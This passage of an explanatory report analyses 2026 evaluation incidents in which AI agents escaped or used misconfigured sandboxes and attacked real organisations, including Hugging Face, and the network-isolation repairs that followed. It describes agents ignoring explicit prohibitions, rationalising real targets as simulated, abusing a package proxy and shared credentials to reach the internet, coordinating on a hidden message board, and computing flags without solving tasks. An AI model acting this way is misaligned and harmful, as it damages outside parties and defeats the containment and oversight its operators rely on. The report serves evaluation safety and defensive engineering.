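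Little in the models' reasoning suggests that more background information would solve the problem. In runs where a model attacked, it reasoned explicitly about real-world harm 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification. All the ones they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

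### Checking that a task can be solved

After the incident, UK AISI committed to adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. The simplest solvability check, like the one for Terminal-Bench, runs a stored reference solution in the sandbox before the evaluation, under the same network rules and resource limits as the agent. This can detect offline targets, missing files and packages that the sandbox cannot reach.

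A script that follows a stored solution would probably have missed the July fault, because the challenge was solvable and the script never reads the prompt. To find a misleading prompt, a person or another model has to attempt the task using only the text the agent will receive once the harness has filled in all the settings. Every version of the prompt needs its own check, because the July fault affected only some runs.

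A task that has passed its checks can still become impossible during a run. Machines in a cyber range may crash, sometimes because the agent has overloaded them. The harness can detect this by testing the targets at intervals, and end the run when one stops responding. This also makes the score more accurate, because the log will record a broken environment rather than a failure by the model.

Solvability checks are of little use when the testers do not know of a solution. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had hardened, with no planted attack path. A rule that every task must have a known solution would have excluded this range, and the institute would not have learned that the models could break into it. An agent may use up its whole budget on such a range without making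 progress, so the testers have to set the network boundary assuming that it will.

### What the prompt should forbid

UK AISI had not told its agents to keep away from outsiders on the internet or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It said the need for such instructions had not previously been clear for models with alignment training.

Scope instructions are more reliable when they state rules than when they describe the environment. The rule "Act only on the addresses listed below" remains correct whether the network is open or closed, but the description "You have no internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. This happened in other incidents in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reports that in evaluations built by one of its partners, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected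 it to the open internet. OpenAI reports the same combination in a test that Irregular ran on its models. An agent that accepts the description has a reason to treat every system it can reach, including real ones, as part of the exercise.

Useful rules for a cyber range would list the permitted targets and forbid creating accounts, contacting people or changing anything elsewhere. They would also instruct the agent to stop and report if it finds no permitted route, which gives a blocked agent an acceptable way to finish. However, an agent may then give up on a task that is merely hard, which would understate its ability. Testers can estimate this effect by running a sample of tasks with and without the instruction.

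Explicit rules also make transcripts easier to interpret. If the prompt forbids attacks on outside systems, any such attack is clearly a violation, and testers don't have to argue about what the agent should have inferred. But an agent can ignore a rule, as the three attacks after "DO NOT ATTACK" showed, so the network settings have to block what the rule forbids.

### Justifying internet access

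Before the incident, UK AISI used fine-grained network controls in all of its evaluations except those on cyber ranges, which usually had open internet access. It said it left the ranges open because agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would have the internet. The first reason is weak, since a package mirror can supply most tools, but an attacker's conditions are harder to reproduce without open access.

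The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier generations of models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The risk could grow even if the ranges' settings and the reasons for them stayed the same. Approval for internet access should therefore cover a specific model on a specific evaluation and lapse when the testers bring in a more capable model.

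UK AISI committed to three changes before resuming its highest-risk evaluations: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of receiving it by default. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI reported that it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. It had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. UK AISI said that this first phase was enough to resume most evaluations, but that more work remained.

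Later in October, Anthropic confirmed that internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) requires the new environments to prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". So far the public account of the repairs comes from the institute itself, which is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review of the incident.

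### What an offline test loses

Irregular, whose evaluations were among those that went wrong in the summer, defends some internet access during evaluations. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* concedes that controlled access may let models exceed their boundaries but calls it "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers rely on the internet. An agent that cannot look up a newly published vulnerability or fetch an unusual tool may fail at an attack it could carry out after release. Irregular sells such evaluations and has an interest in keeping them possible, but that does not make the argument less valid.

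Open internet access also affects scores, however. CAISI's agents found walkthroughs of capture-the-flag tasks online, and some of UK AISI's agents picked up material left behind by earlier runs. A real attacker would not find a walkthrough for a particular company's network, so an online test can be less realistic than an offline one when the exercise's solutions are public.

An isolated environment may also look artificial to the agent. In an experiment published in April 2026, UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out that it was being evaluated and identified the institute by name. UK AISI warns that an agent which recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This is a bigger problem for tests of what a model is inclined to do than for tests of what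 it can do, although an agent could also hide its abilities.

Testers can also have a second model simulate the internet, which lets them study attacks on outsiders without putting anyone at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 such scenarios and ran eight models on them. Each scenario had a cybersecurity challenge and unrelated parties the agent might attack. In pre-release simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

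The method may become less reliable as models get better at detecting simulations. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra's results out of the replay experiments because it showed so much awareness of being in a simulation. If an agent attacks a target it correctly believes is fake, that does not show it would attack a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

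Running the same tasks online and offline, with close supervision of the online runs, can partly measure how much going offline lowers the success rate, but small samples will show only large differences. If about half the runs succeed in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of runs per condition. With 20 runs each, that is about 16 percentage points. With 200 runs each, it falls to 5 points, and a true gap of 10 points would begin to stand out from chance. Two hundred supervised runs with internet access is more than the 122 in which UK AISI's incident took place, so for most evaluations it makes more sense to start offline and add only the outside resources each task turns out to need.

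## Network isolation that was assumed and not in place

Starting an evaluation offline protects outsiders only if the sandbox has no internet connection. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cyber evaluations had run with an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built them, knew about. Agents in those evaluations had broken into the systems of real organisations while looking for the flag in a capture-the-flag task.

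After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents involving six runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed that incident on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to security. This wider search found nothing else as serious.

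### Seven runs with an open connection

All four incidents had the same basic setup. The agent received a fictional scenario and a target machine. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, and production safeguards were off. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

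| Model | What led the agent outside | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the target | It took credentials and user data and, in one run, deleted a user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software registry | Its malicious package ran on 15 systems, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
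| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically partway through | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It took credentials, changed a system's settings and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

The damage could have been worse. The registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. But neither of the two outside organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

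In two of the incidents the target worked when the run began and disappeared later, so a solvability check at the start would have passed. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 mistakenly gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run with a command meant for that purpose, but the command failed because of a second misconfiguration, in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

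Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. These rates cover only runs in which an agent used the open connection to attack someone. The connection may have been open in far more runs. An agent that solved its task inside the simulated network would have had no reason to use it.

### The company that turned out to be real

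Opus 4.7 was running an evaluation that tests whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such names don't belong to anyone, but the check missed that this one matched a real domain.

According to Irregular, the instructions gave the agent the company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses. Most agents kept to those addresses. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 worked on the simulated target for about 1,800 actions before it searched more widely and found the real company. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

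The agent also found accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Irregular has confirmed that models from several of its customers attacked the domain. Competing developers had used the same faulty scenario, which exposed the company to several of their models. OpenAI reports that after the same kind of name clash, one of its models exploited a basic vulnerability in a real site, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

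In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gave three explanations for the clash: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain later. He argues that only one can be the real cause. The first two seem compatible, since a reviewer can overlook an obscure domain, but Woodward is right that the fix depends on the cause. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run, which helps if the domain was registered after the original check, but if it already existed, the check itself needs to improve.

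Woodward also objects to Irregular's statement that the developers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they share an underlying issue. Irregular traces that issue to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of its incidents came from a different scenario and only one involved a name clash. Better names would have protected one company, but the open network was enough for the other three incidents to happen.

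### A gap between two organisations

Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic describes the prompt, which contained a false statement about internet access, as its own. Neither company compared the prompt with the actual network before the runs began. Doing so would have exposed the contradiction.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have had a reasonable basis for their assumptions. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run offline, so its staff would expect the same of a new one. Irregular sometimes deliberately provides internet access because it considers this necessary for realism. When both arrangements are normal, someone has to write down which one applies to each test. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each challenge's setup and assumptions. It also describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for at least thousands of simulations,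 which leaves little time for a joint review.

The companies describe the fault differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and an editor's note in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) corrects the story to reflect this. Meta, which had a similar incident, attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. In their accounts, neither Anthropic nor Irregular identifies the faulty setting or says whose job it was to check it, so other evaluators can't learn from them where to look for the same mistake. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which avoids an argument over blame.

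The network configuration mattered so much because almost nothing else kept the agents off the internet. Anthropic's production cyber classifiers were off during the tests. Anthropic later ran them on the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. The prompt set no boundary and wrongly described the network as closed, which undermined the remaining protection, the model's own judgement.

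Anthropic had spent the spring on a company-wide security effort and redirected roughly 150 product engineers to it. Anthropic concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The danger in this case came from what the agent could do to others. The usual approach to security focuses on what an intruder could steal, so an evaluation range containing only fictional data looks low-risk.

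A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose that 1 in 100 environments has an unintended open path, and that a connection test catches 95% of them. Only 1 in 2,000 environments would then be used with an open path. A second person who misreads the configuration file in the same way as the first might catch almost none of the open paths.

### Harness failure or model failure

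In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that its models had used an open path without hacking their way out, that the prompt had misled them, and that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. By the end of August, the company no longer considered the causes purely operational. In September, it said the models had also shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

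Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. To test those statements, its researchers replayed the runs from chosen points with edited evidence, much as UK AISI did with its own incident.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most troubling. When fresh copies of the model saw each tool output from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of samples in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of samples, with or without that evidence. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading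 the package by the original route, but in 22% of samples it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that the company was real but assuming it had permission to attack. Without any edits, it acted against the site in about 69% of samples, and adding a record of the company's registration made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining actions were nearly all limited to reading. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the incident that Anthropic assessed in July as having the most serious impact.

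In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as one reason for optimism. When the researchers replayed the point where it made that decision, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of samples, so the original outcome may have been lucky. But another replay supports the operational explanation. The researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it did so in every sample within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also looked for a way to end the task, but that option was broken.

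Some of the model's faults also had organisational causes. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, but it released a version without that training, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers omitting the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Many training tasks also use simulated websites, which may bias models towards concluding they are in a simulation when unsure.

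Irregular interprets the name-clash incident more narrowly, saying it shows nothing notable about any specific model's behaviour because the site had weak security and most frontier models could easily exploit it. This is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't explain why most runs stayed inside the simulation, or why models responded so differently to the same evidence in Anthropic's replays.

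Anthropic's September account deserves more weight than its July one because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic's product. But it is still the developer's own account, and Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the results. METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from beyond the period when they occurred.

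### What the replication rates mean

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the problem from scratch. The agent receives a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, and a second model simulates the internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

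With 150 runs per model, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 76% to 88% for Mythos 5 and 25% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, and all the models faced the same faulty task. What happens after the environment fails therefore depends heavily on the model, which is evidence against a purely operational explanation.

The rates cannot be turned into shares of blame, however. Harm to an outsider requires both an open path and an agent that misuses it:

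P(harm) = P(open path) × P(harmful action | open path).

Harm is the product of the two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero, and it can't be divided into shares such as 82% for one and 18% for the other. The formula is more useful for comparing repairs. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would reduce severe actions in this scenario by about 60%, since 33/82 is about 0.40. Closing the path would protect outsiders completely, whichever model was running, unless the agent found a way to break out.

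The rates also do not predict how often models would do this in practice. The simulating model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the task had no legitimate solution. In every harmful run that the researchers reviewed, the agent had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. A low rate is not very reassuring either, because Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 22% of its simulated runs, yet it was the model that attacked a real company in four separate evaluation runs.

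### Other cases of unintended access

The problem predates 2026. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 described a capture-the-flag run in which the target had failed to start. The model kept trying, found a misconfigured management interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to obtain the flag. The episode stayed within OpenAI's own test infrastructure.

Meta's case resembles the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) quotes a statement from Meta that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's containment and how it authorises tests with reduced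 safeguards. Most public details come from Meta's short statement and press reports, which leave the model's reasoning and the extent of the damage unclear.

Frontier Security, a US startup that tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, reported that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, downloaded the benchmark's answers and read the solution. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*.

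The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 did not need to hack anything, although headlines described a breakout. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the sandbox's configuration was at fault. If the network path was open, the sandbox was misconfigured, and the incident would be little evidence of whether Kimi K3 could escape a closed one. The score was invalid in either case because the model had copied the answer.

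On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a broader set of unintended actions on live websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

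These cases are relevant to the dispute over cause because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the detailed examples arose in work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. In September, Anthropic thought the misaligned behaviour in its cyber incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases are milder, but in them Claude showed a related tendency without being told to attack anything.

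Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the incidents. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms its security and monitoring measures. Southern (2026) also reports this in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Blocking outbound traffic and checking that it is blocked

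Anthropic's main fix is to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to verify before every evaluation that access is blocked. It now applies the same rule to its outside testers. The only outside connection it permits by default is to the model's API.

If a network allows all traffic except what its rules forbid, a forgotten rule leaves an opening that nobody notices. If the network blocks traffic by default, a forgotten rule usually breaks something the task needs, such as a package installation, and the testers investigate. The mistake may delay them by a day or spoil some scores, but it doesn't expose anyone outside the network.

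Network isolation has to be the default, set where the author of a single test cannot remove it by accident, as can happen when a custom file replaces Inspect's automatic configuration. One option is to enforce it on the network around the sandboxes as well as inside each one. Anthropic had already set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but this did not protect environments that a contractor ran elsewhere.

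Network isolation should be verified by trying the forbidden connections, because a configuration file records only what someone intended. The test should run from every machine in the environment. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent's path to the internet ran through other machines in the exercise, so a test from the agent's own machine could have passed. The test should also try a few connections that ought to work, such as one to the target, because a broken testing tool that can't connect to anything would make an open network look closed. If any forbidden connection succeeds, the harness should not start the run.

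A connection test finds a misconfiguration much more efficiently than a search for its consequences in transcripts. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99^6). A connection test could have found the open path before any agent used it. At ten seconds per test, testing before every run would take about 390 hours of machine time, which is little compared with evaluations where a single run can last more than a day.

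A test at the start of a run cannot catch a setting that changes later, so long runs need repeated checks. Such a test also cannot detect an unknown flaw that would allow a sandbox escape. For now, misconfigurations seem to be the more common problem at Anthropic. When the company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

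## Shared services and credentials inside the boundary

A sandbox that passes a connection test can still have a route to the internet through another machine. In July 2026, the network controls in OpenAI's evaluation environment blocked direct connections, but the sandboxes could reach an internal package service that had internet access. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get online and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

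### What a closed sandbox still depends on

Package mirrors come in two kinds. A static mirror holds packages that an operator has chosen in advance, so it needs no internet connection while the evaluation runs. A caching proxy fetches a package from a public registry the first time a sandbox requests it and keeps a copy. The proxy is more convenient because nobody has to predict what the agents will need. But it must have an internet connection and act on requests from inside the sandbox. If it doesn't check those requests properly, an agent can use it to reach network locations that the sandbox cannot.

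OpenAI ran a commercial caching proxy, Artifactory, on its own servers. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI explains that it wanted to limit direct contact with public registries and make package installation more reliable. Some workloads could also fetch web pages through a separate cache with centrally enforced rules.

Many sandboxes let agents contact package registries and block almost everything else, as Willison notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI was using such a sandbox to run ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The academics who built ExploitGym restricted their agents' network access in the same way.

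Sandboxes and target machines start from software images kept in image stores. An agent that can alter a stored image can control every machine that later starts from it. During the incident, agents replaced a trusted image in the package service's cache with one of their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

Some agent software runs inside the sandbox and calls the model itself, which makes the model's API another dependency. The sandbox then needs network access to the API and usually a key. METR's platform avoids this by making all model calls from outside the sandbox. A relay that accepts only model requests can limit this access, but it is another shared service that has to be secure.

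### Separate runs with a common place to write

OpenAI gave each run its own container and, in most settings, intended the agents to work alone. But many runs logged in to the same package service with the same credential. That credential let an agent write files as well as install packages, and agents in other containers could read those files.

The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI knows of in the package service dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file but could not reach it. It left a note in the service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability. By 26 May, they had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information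 from the board.

A shared credential makes such activity harder to stop because an operator cannot revoke it for one run without cutting off the others, and the service's records show many agents as a single user.

Sharing a service can also let a discovery spread further. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw. If every agent has a private copy of the service, only about 10 will find the flaw. If they all use one service that can carry messages, the first agent to find it can tell the rest, and the chance that at least one finds it is still above 99.99%.

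### A repair that lasted two days

On 26 June, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw and gained administrator access to the package service. By 4 July their activity was so heavy that the service stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, built a new instance and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It also blocked the vulnerable functions it had identified and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had received several alerts by then, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand how significant the message board was.

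The rebuild erased the message board but left in place the conditions that had made it possible. Sandboxes could still reach the service, agents could still write to it without the old credential, and it was still connected to the internet. Agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new instance started, and had a new message board later that day.

On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service. A test of direct connections from that machine would have indicated that the network was closed, so operators also have to test what each reachable service can be made to do.

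### Inside Hugging Face

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the message board |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's production servers and then run their own commands on them |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copy private data |
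| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. They also took over a security-testing application that another organisation ran on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

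Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were affected but does not name them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used exposed credentials to access several outside services but actively exploited only Hugging Face and one other.

Hugging Face had to investigate the attack without knowing who was behind it. Willison recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself.

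The damage inside OpenAI continued after Hugging Face had closed its systems. Earlier agents had stolen the key that the package service used to issue credentials and left it in a part of the cache that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key and gave themselves administrator access. In further intrusions that day, agents took control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys. OpenAI's responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

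### Impossible tasks and an imagined grader

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

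Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible by the intended route. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board.

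ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 700 solved tasks, because if all of those were solved as intended, at most 22% could be impossible. One possible explanation is that some of the recorded successes used a different route, which OpenAI's grader would not have detected because it checked only for the correct flag.

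The agents' beliefs about the grader also affected the attack. Early on, agents worked out how to compute their flags without solving the tasks, but they had read ExploitGym's published description and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed check worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions but also says that many agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of the check they imagined. They could have submitted the flag at any time, and ExploitGym as OpenAI ran it would have recorded a false success.

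METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But its three researchers had six days on site, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, which could make their reasoning look more innocent than it was. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's security measures or planned repairs.

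OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of so many flaws may have been rare, but its parts were not new. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and some of the agents in the July evaluation ran a model that had trained while the first message board was open.

Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. When a broken environment leaves no legitimate solution and the grader rewards a workaround, training can strengthen the model's tendency to look for them. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed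 to the model behind most of the attack. A fault in training infrastructure can therefore affect a model's behavior in later evaluations, even after engineers repair the fault.

### The rebuilt environment

OpenAI began its second repair on 20 July and this time changed the environment's structure. It cut the sandboxes off from the package service and later removed the service from the environment. It initially blocked all outbound traffic, and it required every workload there to run in a micro VM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

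By late August, OpenAI had described a more permanent design in which high-risk workloads have two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Further restrictions stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open a path to the internet. Some research workloads can still fetch live web pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

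The October design went further. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. On the same day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* introduced what the company calls an offline world. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that OpenAI saves and indexes many real web pages in advance, and models practise searching and browsing on these copies. The models' code runs in restricted containers inside lightweight virtual machines, with firewalls and identity controls outside them.

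This is close to what an outside critic had recommended. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying packages. He proposed that agents request packages from people or other agents outside the boundary, who would place them in a read-only location. This would have removed the agents' ability to write to the store and the store's need for an internet connection, two of the properties that mattered most in July. It would also have slowed any task that needed an unexpected package.

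Keirstead also pointed out that high-security tests often use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. A diode is harder to use on a single sandbox, because the harness has to send commands in and read results out. It could more easily enclose a whole facility containing the model, the harness and the sandboxes.

An offline copy can also bring back the problem that led to the message board. In May, agents got stuck on tasks that depended on files they could not reach. Any page or package missing from the offline copy will leave other agents stuck in the same way. Running solvability checks inside the offline environment would reveal many of these gaps.

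Going offline does not remove every shared service. Huxiu reports that the rebuilt environment still needs connections for metrics, logs and identity checks, and that OpenAI's red-team agents found a way out through one of these connections before the company fixed it. These services are harder to remove than a package mirror because operators need them to run and supervise the sandboxes.

### What the repairs cost

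OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Immediately after the incident, it also suspended frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then had to decide workload by workload what could resume. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, were waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

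The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that running its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored use. It stopped all work on the research model behind most of the attack and on models derived from it, and locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The first repair, in early July, interrupted cyber evaluations for only a few days, but it left the agents a path to Hugging Face. Removing the package service at that point would have delayed the evaluations further while engineers prepared packages in advance, though probably by much less than the later stoppage did.

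### Independent layers and common causes

OpenAI concluded from the incident that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The word "independent" makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose that two controls each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

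Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as a stolen administrator credential. Engineers estimate this with a formula known as the beta-factor model:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two controls has a probability p = 0.01 of failing, and a share β = 0.1 of failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900. This is about 11 times the chance if the failures were independent.

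Adding a third control with the same weakness barely helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls all fail | Three controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
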